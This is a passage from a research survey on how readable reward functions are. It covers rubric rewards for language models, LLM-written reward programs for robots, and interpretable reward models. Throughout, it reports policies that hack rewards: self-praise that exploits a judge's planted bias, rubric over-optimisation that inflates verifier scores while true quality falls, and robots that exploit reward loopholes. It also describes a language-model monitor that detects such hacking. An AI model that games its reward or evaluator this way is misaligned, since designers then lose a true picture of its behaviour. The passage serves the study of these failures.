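Wang and colleagues found that when hacking began depended on whether the feature was already associated with good answers. In the first 60 steps on the instruction task, the odds that a successful answer contained self-praise were about half the odds for an unsuccessful one. Training on the real task therefore tended to discourage self-praise at first, and hacking came late. Features that were about as common in good answers as in bad ones came into use much earlier. This pattern rests on only six runs. Because the bonus was planted and fairly large, the experiment also doesn't show how often real judges have biases this easy to exploit.

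A language-model agent that read the training logs detected reward hacking much better than someone reading only the rubrics could have. Wang and colleagues gave the agent the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but did not tell it about the hidden bonus. The agent compared early and late answers and found the start of hacking in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors that judged each step by itself missed three of the six.

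### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* tests a simple remedy. At each training step, the program ignores a random part of the rubric, usually 30 or 50 per cent of the criteria, and computes the reward from the rest. It scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison among them stays fair. Dropout is meant to make shortcuts less reliable. Many rubrics contain a general criterion such as "well organised", and a policy can satisfy it everywhere by opening each answer with a bulleted list. With dropout, that habit earns reward only when the criterion is kept.

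The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as an independent judge. Without dropout, the judge's score on the hardest HealthBench prompts peaked at 31.2 per cent near step 240 and then declined, while the verifier's score on the same answers climbed to 72 per cent. Late in the run, the verifier credited about 98 per cent of the rubric on the training prompts, so a designer reading the training log would have thought the policy was nearly perfect.

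The table shows the independent judge's average score between steps 400 and 600:

| Criteria dropped | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| none | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| about 30% | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| about 50% | 30.1 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The peaks were similar, so a designer who could tell when to stop training would gain much less from dropout. The researchers ran each condition only once, although the results mostly went in the same direction across three model sizes.

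Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same habit and the program drops each independently 50 per cent of the time, both disappear only 25 per cent of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raises this to 50 per cent, and it improved the results further in the experiments. An alternative method, which gave more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most, scored 27.0 per cent in the medical test, worse than the ordinary rubric.

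Named criteria also helped the researchers see where quality was lost. At the end of training, the independent judge passed 31.3 per cent of the criteria about a patient's context when the policy was trained without dropout, and 44.0 per cent when it was trained with half of the criteria dropped. For criteria about communication, the difference was only half a percentage point. A designer with one overall score from each judge could see that something had gone wrong, but not that the policy had become worse at accounting for the patient's context.

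### Grouping criteria by stage of care

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls its rewritten groups protocol-level rubrics. A language model sorts a medical rubric into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. Each group earns its weight only if all its criteria hold. Each group also has a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", which cancels the group's reward whatever else the answer contains.

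This changes which improvements raise the reward most. Suppose a group has four criteria of equal weight, and the policy meets each half of the time, independently of the others. Under a sum, learning to meet one of them every time raises the expected reward by 12.5 per cent of the group's weight. If all four must hold, the same improvement raises the chance of earning the whole weight from 1/16 to 1/8, or 6.25 percentage points. But if the policy already meets the other three every time, learning to meet the last one raises that chance by 50 points. The policy therefore gains less from meeting a few easy criteria and more from completing a stage.

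Compared with the weighted sum, protocol-level rubrics raised appropriateness by 10.8 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 16.3 points for the 8-billion-parameter model. The smaller model still scored much lower on appropriateness than it had before training. The reward still adds up the groups, so the policy can gain by writing more, and its answers were over three times as long as the untrained model's.

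The method also makes failures harder to trace. The judge reads one description of a whole group of criteria and returns one verdict, so a designer can see that the answer failed the stage about emergencies but not which criterion it missed.

### Aiming rubrics at the best answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that errors among the highest-scoring answers do most of the damage. Their argument starts from a standard result. If training maximises reward with a penalty for moving away from the original model, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

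P₀ × e^(r/β),

where P₀ is the answer's probability under the original model, r is its reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, an answer that scores 0.9 gets a boost e⁴, or about 55, times as large as one that scores 0.5. An answer that scores 0.1 gets a boost about 55 times smaller than the one at 0.5. If the reward ranks two terrible answers in the wrong order, the policy hardly changes, because it will rarely write either. If it ranks two top answers in the wrong order, the policy will mostly write the worse one.

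In their calculations, a reward that ranked only the top 10 per cent of answers correctly did nearly as well as a perfect one, once training had moved the policy a moderate distance from the original model. A reviewer who tries a rubric on typical answers may therefore be misled, because even if those answers get sensible scores, the trained policy will mostly write answers from the top of the scale, which the reviewer may never have seen.

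To improve rubrics at the top, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 two strong answers to the same prompt and asked it to write criteria that distinguish them. They repeated this with the two best answers under the new rubric. The table shows results in medicine for policies that started from Qwen3-8B-Base. The win rate is against Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model:

| Rubric | Win rate | HealthBench |
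|---|---|---|
| first draft | 21.7% | 30.0% |
| refined on one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 29.1% |
| refined on one pair of great answers | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| refined on four pairs of great, varied answers | 34.4% | 35.1% |

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and picked the winning responses, so the win rates may partly reflect its preferences. The gain on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by doctors, is smaller but clear. Zhang and colleagues (ICLR 2026) also report that better refinement reduces over-optimisation in longer runs.

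Unlike dropout, refining the rubrics changes what the designer reads. The new criteria could help a designer see more precisely what separates an excellent answer from a good one. But a language model writes them separately for every prompt, so there is more to read, and nobody has tested whether people who read the refined rubrics are better at predicting what training produces.

### Named goals in two Atari games

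The most favourable evidence comes from games. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, rescues divers and shoots enemies. Agents trained on the game's score often learn to shoot enemies and neglect the divers. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb to her child, but agents may collect points by punching monkeys instead.

Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, split each game into a few named skills, such as "rescue divers" and "surface", and gave each skill its own readable reward. A neural network learns each skill. In the most readable version of their system, NEXUS, a short list of rules determines which skill to use. In one game, a submarine surfaces if its oxygen is low or it has collected all the divers. Otherwise, it fights if an enemy is close and rescues a diver if one is available.

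The table compares this version with two standard algorithms trained on the game's score, averaged over six runs:

| Measure | NEXUS | PQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divers rescued in Seaquest | 12.4 | 4.8 | 6.7 |
| Level completed in Kangaroo | 83.8% | 47.3% | 33.3% |

When the researchers removed the enemies from Seaquest without retraining, the NEXUS agent rescued 41 divers, while the other two agents rescued four or five. A designer who had read the rewards and rules would have expected roughly this result from their names.

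However, the readable rewards don't fully explain the agents' success. Emunds and colleagues also trained an ordinary agent with one network, using the same rules to decide which skill's reward it received at each moment, much like a reward machine. It learned some of the skills but did far worse overall. The advantage therefore seems to depend on having separate networks for the skills and explicit rules for choosing between them, which make part of the policy readable too. The agents also received the exact positions of objects from the simulator, so grounding was much easier than in medical advice.

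Designers still need to check a readable reward carefully, as GPT-4o's first drafts show. The draft for climbing in Kangaroo gives 0.1 for every step upwards and deducts nothing for going down, so an agent could keep earning reward by moving up and down the same ladder. The draft for collecting fruit gives 0.2 for every step the agent spends at a bell. Both flaws are visible in a few lines of code. Emunds and colleagues revised the generated rewards by hand before training. They leave to future work a study of how well other people understand the agents.

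## What happens when models write and revise the subgoals

Mahmoud and colleagues' medical training set has about 12,500 prompts with about 26 criteria each, or roughly 325,000 criteria in total. A designer who spent ten seconds on each would need an estimated 900 hours, or more than five months of full-time work, to read them all once. That pace would leave no time to check a criterion against a medical source or add up the weights.

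The fifth premise is that a reward stays legible as it grows and people revise it. Language models now do much of the writing and revising, so a reward can change faster than anyone can read it. But automatic revision can also remove flaws that human readers tend to miss.

### Writing rubrics automatically

In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generated rubrics for about 110,000 prompts. Medicine and writing make up 43 per cent of the prompts, and the rubrics for these two fields average more than 30 criteria each. Reading those rubrics at ten seconds per criterion would take nearly 4,000 hours, or about two working years.

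The program builds each rubric in three stages:

1. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, each draft a rubric. They see a sample answer and a list of principles for good rubrics.
2. A model merges the drafts, removes duplicates and resolves conflicts.
3. A model studies two of the best answers and adds criteria for what makes them exceptional. For example, it might supplement "Is the code correct?" with a question about whether the code handles a certain edge case efficiently.

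The table shows how a policy scored on two medical benchmarks after training on rubrics from each version of the process:

| How models wrote the rubrics | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| one model, prompt only | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| with sample answer and principles | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| with several drafts merged | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| with criteria from the best answers | 66.2 | 79.5 |

Li and colleagues also wrote new rubrics for Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions. Training on the new rubrics instead of the originals raised the HealthBench score from 47.7 to 62.1, so better criteria can substantially improve performance even when the questions stay the same.

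Li and colleagues' final rubrics contain no penalties. Including penalties lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2, which they attribute to the verifier's poor accuracy on negative criteria. But Mahmoud and colleagues suspected that their policy wrote long answers with more errors because its rubrics consisted almost entirely of things to include. Li and colleagues discourage very long answers with a separate penalty outside the rubrics, so a designer who reads only the rubrics doesn't see the whole reward.

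People checked part of this process by grading answers on 940 criteria, and the larger verifiers' grades mostly matched theirs. This is evidence that those verifiers apply the criteria as people would, but not that the criteria are the right ones.

### Rewriting rubrics during training

A rubric written in advance can't cover everything a policy will try. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, where the rubric awards 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers that mention this both get full marks, although one adds the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide and the other adds an irrelevant detail about solubility.

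Their program therefore adds criteria during training. At each step, it pairs eight answers from the current policy with eight from an earlier version. The model o3-mini looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and writes criteria for them. After merging duplicates, the program adds about eight new criteria to the ones people wrote. The new criteria apply only to that step, and o3-mini writes others the next time the prompt comes up.

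People had written about 49,000 criteria for the 3,364 training prompts. If the program added eight per prompt on each of three passes through the data, it wrote about 81,000 more. None of the program's criteria was kept for more than one step.

The table shows win rates in per cent on two tests of general conversation:

| Criteria used in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
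|---|---|---|---|
| none (untrained policy) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| human-written | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| human-written and a fixed general list | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| human-written and new ones at each step | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

The new criteria raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 8.6 points over the human-written ones alone, but by only 2.4 points after adjusting for answer length. A fixed list of general criteria, which a designer could read once, did about as well on the adjusted measure. The fixed list did worse on Arena-Hard and on the researchers' own tests, so constant rewriting probably helps, though by less than one would think from the unadjusted win rate.

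Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for adding criteria. Suppose the designer's real goal is a weighted sum of criteria, some of which are missing from the rubric. They prove that

error in the training direction ≤ S × total weight of the missing criteria,

where S measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to changes in its parameters. If the missing criteria have a total weight of 5 and the model adds one with a weight of 2, the limit falls from 5S to 3S. However, the proof assumes that every criterion in the rubric belongs there and has the right weight. Adding a criterion that the designer would reject could make the error larger.

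In one of their published examples, the prompt asks for an economical way to make a ring-shaped hydrocarbon from glyoxal, but five of the six new criteria listed for one version of the method are about protecting human nerve cells. This is probably a mistake in the figure rather than in training. Anyone who read the list would notice it, but nobody reads these lists during training.

A less obvious problem is that a criterion can fit the prompt but combine several requirements. One requires a plausible synthesis, a justification for each step, and a distinction between established and speculative reactions, although the guidelines for human writers allowed only one requirement per criterion. Criteria with several requirements were also the most common source of false credit in Mahmoud and colleagues' analysis.

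In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) used a changing list of criteria to train a model that searches the web and writes long reports with citations. Before training, GPT-4.1 writes some permanent criteria for each question, based on a web search. During training, GPT-4.1 reads the model's latest answers and adds criteria for new strengths and faults. For example, if the model starts copying its sources word for word to make its citations look accurate, GPT-4.1 can add a criterion that penalises this.

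To keep the list short, the program deletes any added criterion that gives every answer the same score. It then ranks the rest by how much their scores vary and keeps only those at the top. Suppose that four of eight answers use headings and one invents a source. If the two criteria have equal weights, the standard deviation is 0.50 for the headings criterion and 0.33 for the invented-source criterion. If there is room for only one, the program keeps the headings criterion.

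The program also deletes an added criterion once every answer meets it, even if the designer still cares about it. The remaining list therefore shows what distinguishes the policy's current answers, and this may differ a lot from what the designer wants.

The policy's average score on four benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 65.6 during reinforcement learning. Shao and colleagues also separately rewarded formatting, searching and citations, so the changing criteria may account for only part of this gain.

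### Repairing rubrics before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) revises rubrics before training instead. One model, the attacker, tries to write a bad answer that meets every criterion. For example, if the only criterion is that the answer names Paris as the capital of France, the attacker can add that Paris is in Asia. The verifier confirms that the answer gets full marks, and another model confirms that the fault is real and serious.

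A third model then changes the rubric. The program accepts the change only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds the other valid criteria intact. The program stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. The repaired rubrics ranked the better answer higher 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 per cent for rubrics written directly by a model and 74.0 per cent for Zhang and colleagues' refinement method. When the attacker described possible faults instead of writing an answer, the figure was 71.7 per cent. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics got the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons.

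Automatic revision doesn't have to make a reward too long to read. On one set of questions, the average number of criteria per rubric rose only from 4.36 to 4.66. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained on 2,000 prompts, so if those rubrics were about as long, a designer spending ten seconds on each criterion could read all of them in about 26 hours.

The process also produces a record that would help a human reviewer, because each accepted change comes with a bad answer that used to get full marks. Siu and colleagues' participants often failed to find losing plans. Here a program looks for the failures, and a person would only have to judge whether each answer is really bad. Models now do all the checking, and the researchers acknowledge that a mistake by the model that judges quality can end up in the rubric.

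### What a designer can still review

A designer could read a random sample of 300 criteria in 50 minutes, at ten seconds each. If none is faulty, the designer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all 325,000 criteria are, but that could still leave almost 3,250 faulty criteria.

The result is much weaker for problems that appear only in a complete rubric, such as a wrong dose losing fewer points than an explanation gains. Three hundred criteria make up only about 12 rubrics. If all 12 are sound, the designer can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 22 per cent of all rubrics have such a problem. Sampling finds common faults well but can easily miss rare ones, which a policy may find during training.

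Designers can also read the instructions given to the model that writes the criteria. The instructions are short and apply to every prompt. Rezaei and colleagues told the model to use only positive weights, so a reader can expect that the new criteria will never subtract points. But models don't always follow instructions. Li and colleagues ask for 3 to 25 criteria per rubric in their principles, yet their medical and writing rubrics average more than 30. A designer should therefore also check a sample of rubrics against the instructions.

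Designers can review the changes if there are few of them, as with repairs made before training, but this is impractical when a model writes new criteria at every step. Rezaei and colleagues used a model to group the new criteria by theme. The themes included practicality (8.3 per cent of the criteria) and resisting attempts to game the rubric (7.7 per cent). A list of themes could help a designer spot an unwanted trend, but it wouldn't reveal an individual bad criterion, and the designer would have to trust the model's grouping.

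### Reward programs and Eureka

In robotics, models often write the reward as a short program. One program covers a whole task, so designers have much less to read than they would with a separate rubric for every prompt.

Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues introduced in 2023, set the pattern for much of this work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes its loop:

1. A language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, then writes several reward programs.
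2. A policy is trained on each one.
3. The program keeps the reward whose policy did best at the task.
4. The language model sees how each part of that reward changed during training and writes revised versions.

In one run, the model wrote eight rewards for a button-pressing task, with parts for reaching the button, pressing it and staying centred. The best reward led to a policy that succeeded 89 per cent of the time, while the worst led to one that never succeeded. The model then revised the best reward. Castanyer and colleagues' reward machines, by contrast, were criticised and revised before training.

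### What revision changes in a reward program

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026 by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, introduced a benchmark called BIRD for comparing such methods. The researchers tested six methods on up to 21 simulated robot tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing all the rewards. Five of the methods trained 40 policies per search, in five rounds of eight rewards, and the sixth trained four.

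REvolve, which keeps a population of rewards instead of only the best one, did best overall. The results of the other methods were hard to tell apart. The researchers also tested 30 design choices, such as what feedback to give the model, and found that only four clearly helped.

Later rounds brought smaller improvements. The BIRD paper says this is probably because most of the rewards are weighted sums, and later revisions mainly tune the coefficients instead of changing the structure.

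When a model revises a reward through small edits, a designer who understands the first version already knows most of the terms in the fifth, which helps legibility. But a reviewer comparing two versions might see only one changed digit in a coefficient, and that edit can completely change the best policy. Suppose a robot gets w points for every step it touches a button, and 10 points for pressing it, which ends the run. With a discount factor of 0.99, touching the button forever is worth w / (1 − 0.99), or 100w. If w is 0.05, touching it forever is worth 5, less than the 10 for pressing it, so the best policy presses the button at once. If w is 0.15, touching it forever is worth 15, so the best policy never presses it.

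The researchers also measured the distance between each round's best reward and the reward supplied with the task, for four methods on ten robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. A distance of 0 means that two rewards favour the same policies, and unrelated rewards score about 0.7. The distances started at about 0.2 to 0.3, and the average then rose slightly for every method. The distance fell significantly in one of the 40 combinations of method and task and rose significantly in ten.

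A reward's distance from the supplied reward also didn't predict how well the policy trained on it would do. The search found rewards that trained better policies but were no closer to the supplied one, so a designer can't judge a revision by how closely it resembles a reward they already trust.

### Policies that score well and move strangely

Two of the BIRD researchers watched 257 clips of trained policies. They rated how fully each policy completed its task and, for most clips, how natural the movement looked. They didn't know which method had produced a clip, but they did know the purpose of the study. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

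| Tasks | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo (simple moving bodies) | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax (care for a patient) | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

On HumanoidBench, 9 of the 67 learned policies earned more than 75 per cent of the reference reward, which is supplied with the task, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers describe policies that flailed while walking or crawling. They also wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned a similar reward.

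This human-written reference reward is easy to follow. For walking, it combines an upright posture, a forward speed of about 1 metre per second and low effort. It does not require the robot to take steps or face forwards. A reader could notice this, but it is much easier to notice after seeing the robot hop.

The automatic search makes such an omission matter more. Most of the methods selected generated rewards using the reference reward, so a generated reward could be selected for producing the same strange movement. In one Assistax task, a policy scored well for scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

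The study had only two raters, both authors, so it can't show how most people would judge the clips. The raters agreed less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about completion (0.83). Still, nearly all their naturalness ratings on HumanoidBench were the lowest possible, and they were highly confident in every one.

Some methods use a vision-language model instead of the reference reward to judge clips. On low-scoring policies, the model's ratings were about as close to the benchmark scores as human ratings were. On high-scoring policies, its average error rose to about 0.42, compared with 0.23 for people. The model is therefore least reliable when the search is comparing good policies with very good ones.

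### How often generated rewards fail

Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward World Models*, counted failures among rewards generated for 20 tasks with simulated robot hands. They looked at Eureka and a later method called URDP:

| Outcome | Eureka | URDP |
|---|---|---|
| reward and success both stay near zero | 21.2% | 12.6% |
| high reward, but the task fails | 10.4% | 4.7% |

In an example of the first kind, the robot has to lift a pot with two hands, and the language model rewards the pot's upward speed. This signal is so noisy that the policy learns almost nothing. In an example of the second kind, the robot has to open a pair of scissors and gets reward for having them open, so it holds them slightly open and keeps collecting the reward. A careful reader could foresee that the robot can earn this reward repeatedly without finishing. The pot problem is much harder to predict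 from the code, where rewarding upward speed looks sensible.

The researchers' remedy is to learn from experiments which parts of a reward affect success. They trained policies on 14 tasks with many different weights and built a causal graph from the results. A language model then wrote rewards for six new tasks, leaving out any part that had no path to success in the graph. The average success rate was 0.85, compared with 0.09 when a language model guessed the graph from the task description instead.

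So a language model's judgement of which parts should matter was a very poor guide here. Yang, Tong and colleagues didn't test whether people do better, but a designer who approves a reward because its parts sound relevant relies on the same kind of judgement.

### Whether revision helps more than it hides

The case for automatic revision is strongest where people write rewards badly. In a study by Booth and colleagues, more than half of the rewards participants wrote failed in at least some versions of a simple game. A program can train a policy on every draft and discard those that fail, and an attacking model can search for bad answers that a human reviewer wouldn't think of. If the revised reward is better and about the same length, the designer's reading of it is more likely to be right.

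The effect of letting models revise subgoals depends on the test that decides which revisions to keep. If 10.4 per cent of reward functions yield policies that earn a high reward without succeeding, and these failures are independent, a batch of eight has about a 58 per cent chance of containing at least one such function. A sound test of success will reject it. But if its policy can also pass the test without succeeding, the search may select that function because its policy appears to do best. More rounds then increase the chance of finding such a function, while the designer sees only rising scores.

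In the BIRD study, a vision-language model had scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and the researchers discovered this only by watching the clips themselves. They also found inaccurate task descriptions. Reading the reward program more carefully would not have helped with either problem, because the mistakes were in what the search used to judge the program.

*WATERFALL* (Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues, 2026) gives the designer even less to check. In some of its experiments, a model writes reward programs without a stated goal or task description. During training, vision-language models compare clips of the policies, and a model decides whether to keep, drop or rewrite each reward. The researchers acknowledge that the same behaviour can fit several goals. Someone reading the final program could work out what it rewards, but would have no written goal to compare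 it with.

The fifth premise is therefore most plausible for a single reward program or a set of short rubrics repaired before training, because a designer can read the final version and look at the failures that led to each change. It is least plausible for long rubrics that a model rewrites throughout training, since most of the criteria disappear before anyone could read them.

The BIRD paper doesn't measure whether reward programs get longer as they are revised, or whether people get worse at predicting the behaviour those programs produce. An experiment could show some people the first version of a reward and others the fifth, then ask both groups to pick the resulting behaviour from several clips. Including clips like the backwards hop would show whether people notice what the reward leaves out.

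## How far learned reward models can be made readable

The case for subgoal rewards rests partly on their being easier to read than learned reward models, so it weakens if designers can read learned models too. Researchers have tried four ways to make learned models readable: building named scores or specialised parts into the network, learning a decision tree instead of a network, looking for recognisable features inside a trained network, and having another model describe the network's preferences in a rubric.

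### Named scores inside the model

The imagined readout of 40 per cent helpfulness and 60 per cent length comes from *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, which also introduced a model that produces something similar. ArmoRM, released in 2024, calculates a reward in three steps:

1. A language model reads the prompt and the answer and converts them into a list of numbers.
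2. A simple layer turns that list into 19 named scores, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. It learned to do this from answers that already had ratings for these qualities.
3. A small gating network reads the prompt and sets the weight of each score. The weights are never negative and add up to 1.

The reward is the weighted sum of the scores. Suppose that, for a maths question, correctness has a weight of 0.7 and helpfulness has a weight of 0.3, and an answer scores 0.8 for correctness and 0.5 for helpfulness. The reward is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71, and a designer can see that 0.56 of it came from correctness.

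ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary reward model it was built from. The named scores didn't hurt accuracy, but they may not be the reason for the gain, because ArmoRM also learned from the detailed ratings.

Most of the 19 scores turned out to be highly correlated with verbosity. A designer who read "helpfulness: 0.8" was therefore partly reading a measure of length. The researchers corrected this by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score from every other score:

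corrected score = original score − λ × verbosity.

Each λ, which sets the size of the length penalty, was chosen so that the corrected score had no correlation with verbosity in one reference set of answers. The correlation may return in the answers a policy writes after heavy training. The designer also has to remember that the score labelled "helpfulness" is now helpfulness minus a penalty for length.

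The labels needed to train named scores are expensive. Rating both answers in each of 100,000 pairs on ten qualities would take two million ratings. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) tries to reduce this cost. In a concept bottleneck, the network first estimates named concepts and then computes its preference from them. The training program selects only the concept labels it estimates will be most informative. The researchers report that the model learned the concepts from fewer labels and predicted preferences no less accurately. But with fewer labels, more of the training signal comes from the preferences alone, which leaves more room for the reasoning shortcuts described earlier.

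### Experts that specialise without labels

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, try to do without concept labels altogether. Their reward model contains several small scoring units called experts, and a router that reads the prompt and decides how much each expert counts. The reward is

r = Σ πₖrₖ,

where πₖ is the weight of expert k and rₖ is its score. ArmoRM has the same overall form, but here nobody tells the experts what to measure. They learn only from which of two answers people preferred.

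In ordinary models of this kind, the router spreads its weight almost evenly across the experts, and the experts behave similarly. Wang, Mu and colleagues added three terms to the training objective. The first pushes the router to use few experts for any single prompt, the second pushes it to use all of them about equally over many prompts, and the third discourages overly close agreement between experts.

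They tested this on Reddit questions about academic subjects, professional matters, cooking and fiction, without giving the model these categories. In the table, purity is the share of an expert's 50 most strongly routed prompts that belong to its main category. The last column shows how many points more accurate an expert was in its category than the average expert:

| Reward model | Accuracy | Purity | Expert's advantage |
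|---|---|---|---|
| one scoring unit | 70.7% | – | – |
| ordinary experts | 72.9% | 60.8% | −0.4 |
| sparse experts | 70.2% | 84.8% | 5.6 |

The routing often makes sense to a reader. For example, when one person asked whether garlic should rest for ten minutes before cooking because of some chemical reaction, the router gave 88 per cent of the weight to the cooking expert and 12 per cent to an expert that mostly handled science.

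Interpretability lowered accuracy by 2.7 points here and by 1.0 point on a larger set of general comparisons, relative to ordinary experts. On both sets, the sparse model was about as accurate as a model with one scoring unit. However, the sparse model adapted better to new preferences. The researchers froze the experts and retrained only the router on 50 comparisons that reflected a new preference, such as humour or scientific rigour. Accuracy on these preferences rose from 46.3 to 72.1 per cent with sparse experts, and from 43.9 to 53.5 per cent with ordinary ones.

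This is good evidence that the sparse experts do different things, but weaker evidence that people can say what those things are. A language model read the prompts routed most strongly to each expert and wrote a description of that expert, and another judged whether new prompts fitted the description. These judgements had an average correlation of only 0.38 with the actual routing weights, although this was the best result among the models tested.

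### When routing weights mislead

A typical description of an expert is "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem". A designer can learn from this which prompts the expert receives, but not whether the expert rewards a correct proof, a confident tone or a long answer. The same team raised this objection to their own method in *Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026).

To find out what decided a comparison, a reader has to multiply each expert's weight by the difference between its scores for the two answers. Suppose the garlic question has two answers, and the experts score them as follows:

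| Expert | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooking | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.08 towards A |
| science | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.20 towards B |

The model scores B higher because of the science expert, even though the cooking expert has four times the weight, so an explanation based only on the weights would be wrong.

Wang, Mu and colleagues compared ways of choosing example pairs of answers to explain each expert in one trained model. The expert and the whole model preferred the same answer in 78 per cent of pairs chosen by routing weight, and in 93 per cent of pairs chosen by the product of routing weight and score difference. A description based on the second set is therefore more likely to reflect how the model decides.

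Even on those pairs, removing the expert changed the model's preference only 8 per cent of the time, presumably because other experts usually supported the same answer. A designer who deletes an expert to remove an undesirable behavior may therefore find that the model still shows it.

The specialisation may also depend on the set-up. In the second paper, the team trained 20 sparse experts on the Reddit data instead of five. On the prompts assigned to them most strongly, these experts were on average only 0.07 points more accurate than the other experts. This is a large drop from the 5.6 points in the first paper, although the two measures differ slightly.

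### Rewards learned as trees

Decision trees offer a more direct way to make a learned reward readable. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) starts with comparisons between runs, as Christiano and colleagues did. Its program estimates how good each run was, then uses tests such as "is the distance to the goal at least 5.84?" to split the possible situations into boxes. Every situation in a box earns the same reward. The program keeps adding tests that help explain the comparisons, then removes those that add too little to justify a larger tree.

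In one experiment, 62 people compared runs in four simulated tasks, giving about 600 comparisons per task. Agents trained on the resulting trees did well at landing a spacecraft and balancing a pendulum. In the RoboCar task, where a car has to drive to a goal, the agent sometimes reached the goal but at other times made no attempt to. Bewley and Lecue found the reason in the tree, which amounted to these rules:

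| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| very close to the goal | highest |
| fairly close to the goal | small and positive |
| farther away, and well above or below the starting height | negative |
| farther away, near the starting height, facing away from the goal | positive |

The last two rules are mistakes. The car always started facing right, so goals to the right were easiest to reach, and most successful runs stayed in a narrow corridor. The program treated features of those runs as part of what people wanted. Bewley and Lecue give a similar explanation for the reward for facing away from the goal. Because the rules are written out, a designer can see both mistakes and guess that the training runs need more varied starting positions.

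Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, used decision trees that can be trained like neural networks. At each branch, the tree calculates a probability of going left or right. The soft reward is the average value of all the leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each one, and the hard reward is the value of the most likely leaf. If a situation has a 60 per cent chance of reaching a leaf worth 1 and a 40 per cent chance of reaching one worth 0, the soft reward is 0.6 and the hard reward is 1. A reader can trace the hard reward through a few decisions, but the soft reward depends on every branch.

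The clearest example is CartPole, in which a cart moves along a track while balancing a pole. The pole had to stay within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. The learned tree had only three branching points, which depended almost entirely on the pole's angle. In the training runs, the pole nearly always fell before the cart could leave the track, so the comparisons contained little information about the cart's position.

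Agents trained on this tree's hard reward balanced the pole for all 200 steps from the usual starting position, so a normal test would have shown nothing wrong. When the cart started at the edge of the permitted track, they scored 7.7 on average, compared with 172.0 for agents trained on the true reward. A neural-network reward trained on the same comparisons had the same flaw, but with the tree, a reader could find it before training a policy.

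In the Atari game Beam Rider, the screen flashes yellow both when the player destroys an enemy ship and when the player loses a life. Kalra and Brown's reward tree gave no reward for frames with the flash from a destroyed ship, and they suggest that it had confused the two events. Agents trained on the tree moved to one side of the screen and never fired. Because the tree's input was pixels, Kalra and Brown couldn't read rules about named quantities. They looked at the frames that each branch was most likely to send left or right and guessed what the branch had learned.

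These are the best examples of designers predicting the effect of a learned reward by reading it. But Kalra and Brown knew the true reward in every task, which made the mistakes easier to recognise.

The readable version of the tree also tended to train worse policies as tasks became more complex. The first two rows of the table show how close policies came to the best possible result on grids where images of handwritten digits set the reward. The last two show game scores, averaged over the middle half of the results, for the better of two ways of training the tree:

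| Task | Neural network | Tree, soft reward | Tree, hard reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| digits 0 to 3 | 99.5% | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| digits 0 to 9 | 97.7% | 97.3% | 92.9% |
| Breakout | 48.9 | 29.3 | 16.6 |
| Beam Rider | 254.9 | 94.9 | 64.1 |

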